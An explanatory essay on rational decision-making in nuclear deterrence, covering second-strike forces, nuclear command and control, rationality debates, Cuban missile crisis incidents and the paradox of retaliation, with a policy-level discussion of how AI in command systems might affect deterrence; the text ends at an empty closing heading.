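# Rational decisions in nuclear deterrence, and what AI changes when time is short

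## What nuclear deterrence requires of the people and systems that control the weapons

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by making the opponent expect to lose more than it would gain, chiefly through nuclear retaliation. *Some Thoughts on Deterrence* (Vick, 1983) traces the idea to Thucydides, in whose history an envoy from Corcyra promises the Athenians that an alliance will make their enemies think twice before attacking. Deterrence became central to military policy after 1945, when strategists such as the American Bernard Brodie argued that armed forces, which had existed to win wars, would now exist chiefly to avert them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, but Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, points out that Cold War strategists mostly considered only the United States and the Soviet Union.

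A government can deter by denial, convincing the opponent that an attack will not succeed without excessive losses, or by punishment, threatening unacceptable harm afterwards. Nuclear threats are mostly threats of punishment. No treaty now limits the two largest arsenals. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese leaders, meeting in Shenzhen, reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

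### Striking first and striking back

A first strike is the nuclear attack that opens a war, and a second strike is the retaliation. Counterforce attacks aim at the opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems, not at cities. A government considering a first strike has a reason to choose these targets, because a missile destroyed in its silo cannot be used to retaliate. Deterrence by punishment therefore depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack.

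A force that cannot survive a first strike may invite the attack it is meant to deter. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a lecture on deterrence, gives an example from before the nuclear age. In 1940 and 1941, American officials feared that Japan would invade South East Asia and America's Pacific territories, and the US Army hoped that B-17 bombers in the Philippines would deter it. Japanese aircraft caught many of the bombers on the ground on the first day of the war.

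Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, applied the point to nuclear forces. He was an analyst at RAND, the research corporation where much of deterrence theory took shape, and he was writing against a widespread belief that two nuclear arsenals cancel each other out more or less automatically. The journalist Richard Rovere, for example, had argued that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be madness. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. He estimated that if the bombers were kept at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack on it.

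That figure applies to aircraft at known bases and is little guide to submarines at sea. His list of obstacles is more general. Any retaliatory force must run safely and affordably in peacetime, without false alarms or accidents setting it off. It must survive the enemy's attack. Its commanders must decide to retaliate and communicate that decision. The weapons must then reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences and destroy the target. Much of this is engineering, but avoiding false alarms and making and communicating the decision depend on people and on the systems that inform them.

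When both sides can retaliate after any attack, neither has much reason to hurry. Neither gains by striking first, even when war seems close, and strategists call this condition crisis stability. A government that doubts its forces would survive a first strike may adopt launch on warning, a policy of retaliating when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has exploded.

### Command and control

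Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, communication links and procedures that detect an attack and authorise, send or withhold a launch order. The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that it includes about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars then track the missile. The system uses two independent sources, based on different physical principles, to judge whether an attack is happening, so that a fault in one kind of sensor should not be mistaken for an attack.

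The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* explains that only the US president can order the use of nuclear weapons. This power, known as sole authority, rests largely on policy tradition. The National Security Council first codified the power in 1948. Everyone else in the chain gathers information, advises, transmits the order or carries it out.

Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the standard this system has to meet as "always/never". Crews must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, under any conditions, and a weapon must never go off by accident or without presidential authority. These demands conflict because each extra lock or confirmation that guards against an unauthorised launch can also stop an authorised one after an attack has cut communications. The armed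 services added to the system piece by piece from the 1950s, without an overall design, and Cortino and Murphy report that much of it is antiquated.

Critics have long said that planners neglect the people and systems that control nuclear weapons. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* argued early on that planners should give relatively more emphasis to the supporting parts of the force than to the aircraft and missiles, especially to preserving the flow of information to and from decision-makers.

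Software has long been part of that flow. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the AI now entering NC3 as narrow, meaning that engineers build each tool for one bounded task. Early-warning programs apply fixed rules to satellite and radar data to identify a missile launch, and human operators then validate the results. At NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, a tool named Pathfinder merges data from more than 300 sensors into a single picture. Some of these tools provide decision support, which means they sort information, assess a situation or propose options but leave the decision to a person. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, wants AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop.

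### The deterrence condition

The reasoning that all this machinery supports fits on one line. Let *G* be what an attacker would gain if no retaliation followed, *L* what the attacker would lose if it did, and *p* the probability of retaliation as the attacker perceives it. If the attacker counts staying at peace as zero, the threat deters when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

The left side is the expected loss and the right side is the expected gain. Vick works through the same comparison as a decision tree. With a gain of 10, a loss of 10 and an 80% chance of retaliation, attacking has an expected value of −8 + 2 = −6. Peace is worth 0, so the attacker holds back. When the gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the attacker breaks even at a 50% chance of retaliation.

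In a nuclear conflict, the potential loss is much larger than the potential gain. If the gain *G* is 10 and the loss *L* is 1,000, the break-even probability is *G* / (*G* + *L*) = 10 / 1,010, or just under 1%. Any perceived probability of that loss above this level is enough to deter.

A leader who believes the chance of retaliation is 0.5% expects a loss of 5 and a gain of 9.95, and so attacks. If the true chance is 50%, the attack is a catastrophic mistake, with an expected value of about −495 on the same scale, but the leader acts on the believed chance. Similarly, an opponent who believes in a retaliatory force that would in fact fail still holds back. Deterrence therefore depends on the opponent's belief, and the weapons matter because they are the main evidence for it. Wohlstetter warned that a careful enemy would examine that evidence closely, looking for the weakest point between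 peacetime operation and the completed strike.

The units are arbitrary. Vick cautions that such numbers suggest a precision nobody can achieve, and he finds little evidence that leaders calculate this way. The inequality shows what someone who maximises expected value should conclude, not how governments behave.

A more terrible nuclear threat cannot substitute for a believable one. In theory, as the opponent's potential loss grows without limit, the probability of retaliation needed to deter it shrinks towards zero, so a small arsenal with a faint chance of use would seem sufficient. Vick rejects this conclusion because people treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. For example, people travel by air despite a small risk of death, which they would never do if they regarded death as an infinite loss. Nobody knows where a particular leader's threshold lies, so the deterring side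 has to keep the perceived chance of retaliation well above zero in every scenario the opponent might consider.

How much risk leaders will accept is also unsettled. In *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence*, Boyd (2016) observes that American policy treats even one act of nuclear terrorism as intolerable, yet the country keeps forces configured for pre-emptive counterforce strikes. Such forces imply at least some tolerance for retaliation that could be many times worse. If that reading is right, a 1% threshold is optimistic for some leaders. However, Boyd infers this tolerance from the design of the forces, and a government may build an option it would never use.

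The assumption that peace is worth zero needs the most care because it fails in a crisis, when a leader may think that war is coming anyway. If the gain and loss stay the same but the leader sees an even chance that waiting will end in an enemy first strike worth −1,000, waiting is worth −500. For the threat to deter, attacking must look worse than that, so the perceived probability of retaliation must exceed 510 / 1,010, or about 50%. This is about fifty times the earlier requirement, and the entire increase comes from the leader's fear that the opponent will strike first. Using a two-sided model that he credits to Daniel Ellsberg, another RAND analyst, Vick concludes that each state must look certain to retaliate and unlikely to attack.

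### What the inequality takes for granted

Someone has to compare the two sides of the inequality and act on the result. Chatham House describes deterrence as resting on a "nest of assumptions", the core one being that decision-makers can rank their preferences rationally and will act on them, with more caution the closer they come to nuclear war. Research on how people choose under stress gives reasons to doubt this. But to be rational in this sense, leaders need only weigh consequences by their own values, however unpleasant those values are.

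Leaders do not fire the weapons themselves, so an order to retaliate has to reach crews who will carry it out. An opponent who expects the order to fail will assign a lower *p*. The crews also must not fire without an order. Otherwise war could start even when both governments satisfy the inequality and have chosen peace.

A third requirement is accurate perception, because every quantity in the inequality is an estimate. The would-be attacker estimates the other side's resolve and whether its weapons would survive. The government under threat has to judge whether a warning is genuine and what the opponent intends. A misperception (a mistaken belief about an opponent's intentions, capabilities or actions) can reverse a leader's decision even when the leader's reasoning is sound.

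The inequality leaves out time, which matters because checking a warning, consulting advisers and reaching the crews all take some. Decision time is what remains for judgment in the minutes before impact, after subtracting the time needed for detection, assessment, briefing and the transmission of orders. Cortino and Murphy note that even the first Soviet intercontinental missile, in 1957, could reach the continental United States in less than thirty minutes. An attacker can prepare for months and choose when to strike, while the defender must work within whatever time is left. A defender confident that its forces would survive can wait until after impact to decide.

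### The argument that AI magnifies the failure

Many worries about AI and nuclear weapons share a common structure. Stated premise by premise, it runs as follows.

1. Deterrence depends on leaders who weigh consequences, forces that obey them, accurate perception, and enough time to use all three.
2. These conditions sometimes fail.
3. The less time there is, the likelier a failure becomes and the harder it is to correct before weapons fly.
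4. AI in nuclear command and control shortens the time, or hides errors, or multiplies them.
5. Interference, by hacking or by false signals, makes automated systems hard to trust.

Therefore AI magnifies the failure of deterrence.

Deterrence depends on these requirements only in a fairly weak sense, because it tolerates a good deal of error. If the losses are a hundred times the gains, a leader who puts the chance of retaliation at 5% when it is really 90% still holds back. Not every lapse leads to war, but deterrence can fail when lapses are large enough, or coincide, and there is too little time to notice them.

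The premise about what AI does includes three alternatives, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Cortino and Murphy expect decision time to shrink because of hypersonic missiles, which are fast and hard to track, rather than because of AI. They fear that an adversary could use AI to disrupt orders or sensor data, causing confusion and slowing reactions. If AI speeds up the analysis, as Strategic Command hopes, commanders might have more time left for judgment.

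Interference includes breaking into the software and spoofing, which means feeding a sensor or system false signals that pass for real ones. Either can do harm without corrupting a launch order. Operators who know that a display might be false must decide how much to trust it, and they may dismiss a true warning or accept a false one. Cortino and Murphy add that a state hit by an AI-enabled cyberattack could mistake it for an attack on its nuclear capabilities, and could blame the wrong country.

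The conclusion is that deterrence is more likely to fail, or its failures are harder to correct, with AI in the system than without it, given the same leaders, weapons and warning times. A false alarm from 1980 can show that perception fails under pressure, but evidence about the difference AI makes is needed to show that AI magnifies the failure.

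## What "rational" means in deterrence theory, and where leaders and organisations fall short

Deterrence theorists and their critics have argued since the 1960s about whether leaders are rational enough for nuclear threats to restrain them. They often misunderstand one another because "rational" has at least three meanings, and a leader can be rational in one sense but not in another.

Instrumental rationality means choosing the action that best serves one's goals, given one's beliefs. The chooser's preferences have to be consistent, so a leader who prefers peace to a border war, and a border war to surrender, must also prefer peace to surrender. Zagare (2013), in *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now*, accepts that these goals may be emotional or even disastrous, and may rest on false information.

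A leader is substantively rational if their goals are also sensible and their beliefs accurate. This is what most people mean when they call a leader rational. Suppose a leader believes, on poor evidence, that his air defences will stop every incoming missile, and attacks a nuclear power for that reason. He is instrumentally rational but not substantively rational.

The "as if" assumption concerns prediction only. The economist Milton Friedman, who made it famous in 1953, gave the example of an expert billiard player. An observer can predict the player's shots by assuming that he knows the geometry, even if he has never calculated an angle.

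The term "procedural rationality" is best avoided because it has conflicting meanings in this literature. Zagare uses it for a nearly all-knowing decision-maker who weighs every option, while Knopf, Harrington and Pomper (2016), in *Real-World Nuclear Decision Making*, use it for someone whose preferences are consistent.

Claims about deterrence differ in how much rationality they need:

| Claim | What it needs | Reason |
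|---|---|---|
| Raising the expected cost of an attack makes a leader less likely to attack | Instrumental rationality | The leader only has to notice the cost and dislike it |
| No leader will start a war that would destroy the leader's own country | Substantive rationality | The leader must value survival above the prize and see the destruction coming |
| Across many disputes, states with believable threats suffer fewer attacks | The "as if" assumption | Individual leaders may err if behaviour fits on average |
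| This state will not launch its weapons during this crisis | Substantive rationality and control of the forces | One exception is enough |

The assumption that people act "as if" they were rational works best in economics, where one buyer's mistake hardly affects a market. Knopf and colleagues object that nobody can dismiss individual mistakes when a single failure of deterrence could do so much harm. Even a theory that correctly predicted 99 crises in 100 might be a poor reason to feel safe, because deterrence could fail in the remaining one.

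### The case for a simple theory

In the 1970s and 1980s, several scholars studied individual international crises and concluded that leaders did not behave as deterrence theory predicts. Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, admired the historical work but rejected the conclusion. They thought case studies were essential for identifying which factors matter and for suggesting generalisations that a theory should explain. However, they called the procedures "so biased as to be useless" as tests of deterrence theory.

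One source of bias is the choice of cases, because anyone who studies crises is studying occasions when deterrence has already partly failed. Suppose governments are tempted to attack 1,000 times, deterrence stops 950 of them before a crisis starts, and 40 of the 50 remaining crises end in an attack. A historian of crises would find that deterrence failed in 80% of the 50 crises, although it failed in only 4% of the 1,000 cases. The 950 successes would leave little evidence, because governments seldom announce that they have decided not to attack.

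Scholars also classify the same event differently. In 1958 China bombarded Quemoy, an island held by the rival, US-backed government on Taiwan. Achen and Snidal point out that one study treats the crisis as a success for deterrence and another as a failure, while a third leaves it out because it was not acute enough.

Testimony raises a further difficulty, because if a leader's memoir describes a decision made without any calculation, either the theory or the memoir is wrong. Achen and Snidal disagreed with each other about whether leaders often work out expected utilities, but their theory required only that leaders behave as though they did. They also conceded that nobody had a complete mathematical version of the theory, and compared their position to that of people who trusted Newton's laws before physicists fully understood gravity.

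All this is a stronger argument against the critics' methods than for the theory. Achen and Snidal offered a hypothetical reconstruction of President Kennedy's reasoning to show how easily a scholar can make a decision look rational, and they warned readers not to treat it as evidence.

Zagare defends game theorists by arguing that they assume very little. Their players act for reasons, but need not be calm, well informed or wise. He concedes that this definition of rationality is circular, but thinks the circularity is useful. If a leader attacks a much stronger nuclear power, an analyst can always say that the leader must have badly wanted what he stood to gain. To predict the attack, the analyst has to establish the leader's goals and beliefs beforehand.

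Theorists also have to use "rational" consistently. *Perfect Deterrence Theory* criticises an older approach because it could explain the long Cold War peace only by assuming that the same leaders were rational when threats deterred them and irrational when they threatened mutual destruction.

### What the critics found

Lebow and Stein (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory*, identified four assumptions that theorists add to bare rationality to make predictions: would-be attackers are instrumentally rational, take risks to maximise their gains, are not constrained by domestic politics, and know whether they are challenging the existing order or defending it. Lebow and Stein argued that the historical cases contradict these assumptions. The last is doubtful because each side in a dispute may believe it is the one defending itself.

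They found few leaders who took risks mainly for gain. Their examples of leaders who feared a loss include the Japanese government in 1941, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev when he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, and the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat. Sadat attacked Israel in 1973 to recover territory Egypt had lost in 1967, although many governments already believed Israel had nuclear weapons.

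Other leaders misjudged the odds. In May 1967 Egypt's war minister, Shams al-Din Badran, estimated that his forces could handle the US Sixth Fleet if it intervened to help Israel. Lebow and Stein ask whether defenders of deterrence theory would call this a mental disorder, which the theory doesn't cover, or a miscalculation, which counts against the theory. If every such error falls outside the theory, no error can refute it. Lebow and Stein conclude that deterrence theorists were describing "nonexistent decision makers operating in nonexistent environments".

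Most of these attackers faced conventional retaliation, which limits what the cases can show about nuclear threats. The inequality in the previous section makes the difference visible. Let *W* be what a leader expects to lose by leaving things as they are. An attack is then unattractive only if

*p* > (*G* + *W*) / (*G* + *L*)

With a gain of 10 and a conventional loss of 100, a contented leader (*W* = 0) holds back if the chance of retaliation exceeds 9%. A leader who expects to lose 50 by waiting holds back only if it exceeds 55%. If retaliation is nuclear and the loss is 1,000, the thresholds are 1% and 6%. In both cases the desperate leader's threshold is about six times the contented leader's, but a defender can convince him of a 6% chance much more easily than a 55% one. Sadat's decision is therefore weak evidence that a similarly desperate leader would risk nuclear destruction. The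 exception is a leader who fears a nuclear first strike if he waits, as the previous section showed.

### Why successes are hard to count

Paul Huth and Bruce Russett tried to settle the argument with statistics. They collected crises in which one state threatened a second and a third promised to defend the threatened state, and judged that deterrence succeeded in 34 of 58 cases. Lebow and Stein reviewed the same data and accepted only ten cases as genuine tests of deterrence, and at most two of those as successes. The more convincing of the two was an American threat in 1964 that kept Turkey from invading Cyprus. Huth and Russett replied that the Americans had threatened to suspend economic aid, not to fight.

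As evidence of intent, Huth and Russett relied on visible behaviour, such as troop movements and official statements, while Lebow and Stein looked for documents showing that leaders seriously meant to attack or defend. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, thinks both teams overlooked the more basic point that governments choose which crises to enter, partly by guessing how the defender will respond.

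Suppose a hundred governments challenge a defender who looks weak, and only ten challenge one who looks strong. Most of the hundred are only mildly interested in the prize, so when the weak defender makes a firm threat, 70 back down and 30 attack. The ten who challenge the strong defender all badly want the prize, so only two back down and eight attack. In this invented example, the strong defender suffers far fewer attacks, but its threats succeed in 20% of its crises, compared with 70% for the weak defender.

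Fearon distinguishes general deterrence, which stops a challenge from arising, from immediate deterrence, which tries to stop an attack after one has arisen. A believable commitment can improve general deterrence while making immediate deterrence look less successful. Lebow and Stein discarded many cases in which the threats were not very credible. Fearon's argument implies that this would raise the failure rate among the cases they kept, even if every leader were perfectly rational.

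The low success rate is therefore poor evidence of psychological error. But Fearon also faults the older theory for studying the decision to attack without the signalling and bargaining that come before it. Much of the claimed success of nuclear deterrence consists of challenges that general deterrence prevented, which do not appear in any list of crises.

### Leaders with unfamiliar values

The American strategist Keith Payne argued in 2003 that Cold War theorists had wrongly assumed a generic rational opponent. Knopf and colleagues note that this kind of criticism does not dispute that the opponent is instrumentally rational. He still compares costs and benefits, but he may value things the deterring side has not thought of, or care little about losses it considers unbearable.

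A leader who ranks national honour above national survival can foresee the consequences accurately and still not be deterred. Fidel Castro may be an example. On 26 October 1962 he wrote to Khrushchev urging a nuclear strike on the United States if American forces invaded Cuba to occupy it. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled Castro telling him thirty years later that he had expected Cuba's total destruction. Castro did not control the Soviet weapons, so nobody knows whether he would have given the order himself.

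American officials have responded to this problem with "tailored deterrence", which means finding out what a particular leader values and threatening that. Evidence of those values usually comes from the country's history and its leaders' past conduct. An analyst who searches that record after a surprising decision will nearly always find some value that makes the decision look rational.

### Gambling to avoid a loss

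Prospect theory challenges instrumental rationality itself. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who published it in 1979, found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present position. People feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Each additional unit of loss also hurts less than the one before, so people will often gamble to avoid a certain loss.

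Suppose a rebellion will topple an allied government unless a leader sends troops, and he counts losing the ally as a loss of 100. Sending troops offers a 60% chance of losing nothing and a 40% chance of a wider war, which he counts as a loss of 400. The expected loss from sending troops is 160, so a leader who maximises expected value accepts the loss of the ally. Now suppose the leader feels each loss as its square root. Losing the ally feels like −10 and sending troops feels like 0.4 × −20 = −8, so he sends them.

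If he has already accepted losing the ally, he measures gains and losses from his new position. Staying out is worth 0. Sending troops offers a 60% chance of regaining 100 and a 40% chance of losing another 300. On the same scale, sending troops feels worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 17.3, or about −0.9, so he stays out. The final outcomes and their probabilities are identical in the two versions, so someone with consistent preferences would choose the same way in both.

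The square root makes the arithmetic easy but exaggerates the effect. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated a flatter curve, on which people feel losses roughly in proportion to their size raised to the power 0.88. On that curve the leader would accept up to about a 30% chance of losing 400, where a maximiser of expected value would stop at 25%. (This ignores the theory's separate adjustment for the way people weigh probabilities.)

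In most of the supporting experiments, ordinary people choose between sums of money at stated odds, whereas leaders don't know the odds of a nuclear war. Knopf and colleagues warn against applying findings about individuals directly to a state with a large bureaucracy. They conclude that behavioural research does not yet offer a model that can predict what an opponent will do, but they recommend asking whether an apparently aggressive opponent sees itself as preventing or reversing a loss.

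Defenders of rational deterrence can explain many of the same decisions. If Japan's leaders in 1941 expected their position to keep getting worse, attacking may have had the highest expected value of several bad options. To tell the two explanations apart, a historian would need to know the probabilities and values the leaders assigned, and the documents rarely contain them.

### Anger and fear

Brinkmanship is a contest in which each side raises the shared risk of disaster until the other backs down. The economist Thomas Schelling compared it to two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can move closer to the edge, where the ground might give way. In Schelling's account, the danger comes from something outside the threatening leader's control. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) attributes part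 of it to the leaders themselves, because after an accident or a provocation someone still has to decide whether to escalate, and may do so in anger or panic.

Experiments suggest that angry people take more risks and overrate their chances of winning, while frightened people expect worse outcomes and become more cautious. The same incident could therefore lead an angry leader to attack and a frightened one to back down. Pauly and McDermott add that people often want revenge even when it brings no material benefit.

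Pauly and McDermott cite studies of people with brain injuries which indicate that rational decisions depend on emotion. An angry leader who wants revenge and takes it knowing the consequences is instrumentally rational by Zagare's definition. But if anger leads him to overestimate his chance of winning, his beliefs are wrong and he is not substantively rational. In either case, an opponent who had counted on his caution would be in danger.

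The evidence from actual crises is hard to interpret. During the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet ambassador told Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, that leaders in Moscow were angry enough to want to send troops. He may have been reporting their mood or trying to make a threat more believable. Pauly and McDermott present their historical cases as illustrations, not as tests of the theory. They expect the problem to be worse among leaders than in the general public, because narcissism is more common among people who reach high office and narcissists tend to overestimate their control over events.

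### When leaders do not control their organisations

A leader could be rational in all these senses and still be unable to make the armed forces do what he wants. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), Graham Allison argued that analysts habitually explain a government's actions as the choices of a single mind, and he proposed two alternatives. In one, the actions are the output of large organisations, which follow standard routines that leaders can only partly redirect. In the other, they result from bargaining among officials with different interests.

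The Soviet deployment in Cuba illustrates the organisational model. Moscow wanted to keep the missiles secret, but Soviet crews laid out their sites much as they did at home and at first did little to camouflage them, which helped American analysts recognise the sites in aerial photographs. Construction crews following their usual manual could be expected to build this way, whereas a single decision-maker intent on secrecy would hardly have done so.

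Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) applied Charles Perrow's theory of accidents to nuclear forces. Perrow, a sociologist, had argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex, meaning their parts interact in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure quickly leads to another. A rival school holds that organisations can prevent such accidents with backup systems, training and a strong safety culture. Sagan searched American military records and found many dangerous incidents that the rival school would not have predicted. On 26 October 1962, for example, the Air Force went ahead with a scheduled test launch of a long-range missile from a California base where crews had put nuclear warheads on other missiles because of the Cuban missile crisis.

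The optimists can reply that none of these incidents led to an accidental nuclear war. That record is somewhat reassuring, but as Sagan put it, in a line that Pauly and McDermott quote, "things that have never happened before happen all the time". A few decades without an accidental nuclear war cannot establish that such a very rare disaster will not happen.

A leader's orders can add to the danger in ways the leader does not control. In October 1969 President Nixon secretly sent 18 B-52 bombers with thermonuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace, hoping that a controlled impression of risk would alarm Moscow into helping him end the Vietnam War. Pauly and McDermott report that one base used untrained crews to load the aircraft, and that two bombers flew so close together that the Air Force later called the operation unsafe.

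Subordinates may also act on their own. Pauly and McDermott mention Indian commanders who provoked skirmishes in Kashmir without approval from New Delhi, and note that historians still debate how much Pakistan's prime minister knew about his army's plans before its 1999 incursion at Kargil, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. Some governments deliberately accept part of this risk through predelegation, which gives subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Predelegation makes retaliation more likely if an attack kills the leader, but it also increases the number of people whose anger or mistaken beliefs could start a nuclear war.

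### Three incidents on 27 October 1962

On the most dangerous day of the Cuban crisis, both leaders wanted to avoid war, but they could not fully control events. That morning Captain Charles Maultsby was flying an American U-2 spy plane from Alaska towards the North Pole to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights obscured the stars he was using to navigate, and he strayed over eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters to escort him home. Under standard procedure for a nuclear alert, the American fighters carried nuclear-armed air-to-air missiles.

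Kennedy had not chosen to have nuclear-armed fighters escort a lost aircraft. Sagan stresses that the pilots were physically able to fire the missiles, so the main safeguard was their discipline. The American and Soviet fighters never met, and Maultsby landed safely in Alaska. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the aircraft for a nuclear bomber. The main events are well documented, but any estimate of the probability of a nuclear shot is guesswork.

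On the same day, a Soviet missile crew shot down another U-2 over Cuba, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Soviet officers on the island gave the order without permission from Moscow. Kennedy's advisers had already discussed bombing an anti-aircraft site if this happened, but Kennedy did not order a strike. The incident fits Pauly and McDermott's argument that leaders still have a choice after they lose control of an event, and it shows how much can then depend on one person's restraint.

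The third incident involved B-59, one of four Soviet submarines that had sailed for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. American destroyers found it and dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface. The US Navy had sent Moscow a description of the signal, but the Soviet captains later said the description never reached them.

Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, gave the best-known account in 2002. The submarine was short of air and extremely hot, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact Moscow. According to Orlov, Savitsky thought war might already have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer travelling on the submarine, helped calm him, and B-59 surfaced.

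Other veterans of the mission have questioned this story. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov placed the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired close to it. He feared that the captain might take this for an attack, dive and prepare to fight. Veterans also disagree about whether a captain was allowed to fire the torpedo without an order from Moscow. The popular version, in which three officers had to agree and Arkhipov alone refused, is hard to confirm.

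In both accounts, the captain had to judge for himself whether the Americans were attacking him. Kennedy and his advisers did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear weapon.

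## Threats that would be irrational to carry out, and proposals to automate them

On 27 October 1962 Kennedy chose not to bomb the Soviet anti-aircraft crews who had just killed an American pilot. His restraint helped to keep the peace, but an opponent who could always count on such restraint would have little to fear from American threats. Nuclear retaliation raises this difficulty in an extreme form, which philosophers call the paradox of deterrence:

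1. A would-be attacker holds back only if it expects retaliation.
2. If it attacks anyway, the threat has failed, and retaliating cannot undo the damage.
3. Retaliation would kill millions of people who had no say in the attack, could provoke further strikes, and would serve none of the defender's goals.
4. An instrumentally rational defender would therefore not retaliate.
5. A would-be attacker can work this out beforehand, so it expects no retaliation and attacks.

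In *The Logic of Deterrence*, the philosopher Anthony Kenny defends the third step by arguing that a country that had suffered a nuclear attack would have no rational motive to retaliate, not even a purely selfish one.

The last step is weaker than it looks, because a perceived chance of retaliation of about 1% can be enough to deter, as the first section showed. Few attackers could be 99% sure that the survivors of a nuclear attack would calmly decide against revenge. The paradox is a bigger problem when a government makes a nuclear threat over something less than its own survival, such as an ally or a piece of territory, because it would still have a country to lose by carrying out the threat.

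### An intention that is right to form and wrong to carry out

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a superpower that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It cannot safely bluff, because its rival would probably learn the truth through leaks or spies. A sincere threat would very likely work, and the harm threatened is no greater than the harm prevented. But if the rival attacked anyway, the superpower would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might release enough fallout to destroy the human race.

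Kavka assumed that when a catastrophe would involve grave injustice, people should do whatever has the best expected consequences, provided they run only a small risk of doing something inherently evil. On that assumption, the government should form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. People normally judge an intention by the intended act, so planning a murder is wrong because murder is wrong. Kavka argued that a deterrent intention is different because the intention itself influences the rival, and if it succeeds, the government never has reason to carry it out.

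A rational and morally good leader, however, cannot form this intention just by deciding to. To intend something rationally, a person needs reasons for doing it, and here all the reasons are for having the intention. Kavka later illustrated the problem with a puzzle. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a day. The billionaire pays you before you are due to drink it, and you can keep the money even if you don't. Since you know you will have no reason to drink the toxin tomorrow, you will find it hard to form the intention tonight.

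Kavka's leader would therefore have to turn himself into someone who cares more about revenge than about innocent lives, perhaps through re-education. By the same reasoning, a leader who is already vengeful would be wrong to reform. Kavka also mentions that the leader could instead hand the decision to people known to be eager to punish, or to machines programmed to retaliate automatically.

One objection is that a good person who tries to corrupt himself will probably fail, and would do better to bluff. Kavka replies that the person can do both, and that when the threatened disaster is large enough, even a small extra chance of preventing it is worth having. But Kavka concedes that bluffing is usually promising, and that few real situations will meet all his conditions.

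### Whether a good policy makes the act rational

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation, it is also rational to carry it out. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) reconstructs his argument. Gauthier thought people could do better by choosing the most beneficial policy and sticking to it than by picking the best available action at each moment, which is the usual view of rationality. He considered an action that follows from such a policy rational even if, by itself, it leaves the person worse off.

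Suppose a government without a policy of retaliation faces a 10% chance of an attack that would cause it a loss of 1,000, so its expected loss is 100. A sincere policy of retaliation would cut the chance to 1%, but retaliating would add another 500 to the loss through fallout and further strikes. The expected loss would then be 1% of 1,500, or 15, so adopting the policy is better. Yet if the attack comes, retaliating would raise the government's loss from 1,000 to 1,500. Under Gauthier's principle, the government should still retaliate, because the policy was worth adopting and the government knew from the start that deterrence might fail.

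Gauthier thought it inconsistent to accept the policy and reject the action it requires. In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis sided with Kavka against Gauthier, arguing that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong.

Mark Vorobej, another philosopher, raised a more damaging objection, which MacIntosh develops. Even if people should act on whichever policy is best, the best policy changes once an attack has happened. A policy of retaliation might prevent an attack, but after one has happened, retaliating can only add 500 to the loss, so it seems that the government should drop the policy under Gauthier's own principle. A government that foresees this cannot sincerely adopt the policy. MacIntosh concludes that Gauthier's argument fails, and suggests that a rational leader should instead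 change his preferences so that he prefers to retaliate. This is close to Kavka's self-corruption, although MacIntosh regards the change as rational.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew much of his earlier defence. He compared threats with assurances, using the example of two farmers. One farmer assures his neighbour that he will help with her harvest if she first helps with his. Once she has helped, keeping his word still leaves him better off than if he had never given it. He might also threaten to let their shared lane fall into disrepair unless she helps to maintain it. If she refuses, carrying out the threat leaves him worse off than if he had never made it.

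Gauthier still thought a general policy of making threats could be rational. A company might reasonably retaliate against a rival that cuts prices, if the policy has saved the company more over the years than this one price war will cost. This defence fails for what he called an apocalyptic threat, which would bring utter disaster on whoever carried it out, because no past benefit of the policy could make up for the disaster. He concluded that "a rational agent cannot sincerely and wittingly issue an apocalyptic threat", and accepted that a rational agent might therefore be unable to make the one threat that would save her.

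### Whether real retaliation would be pointless

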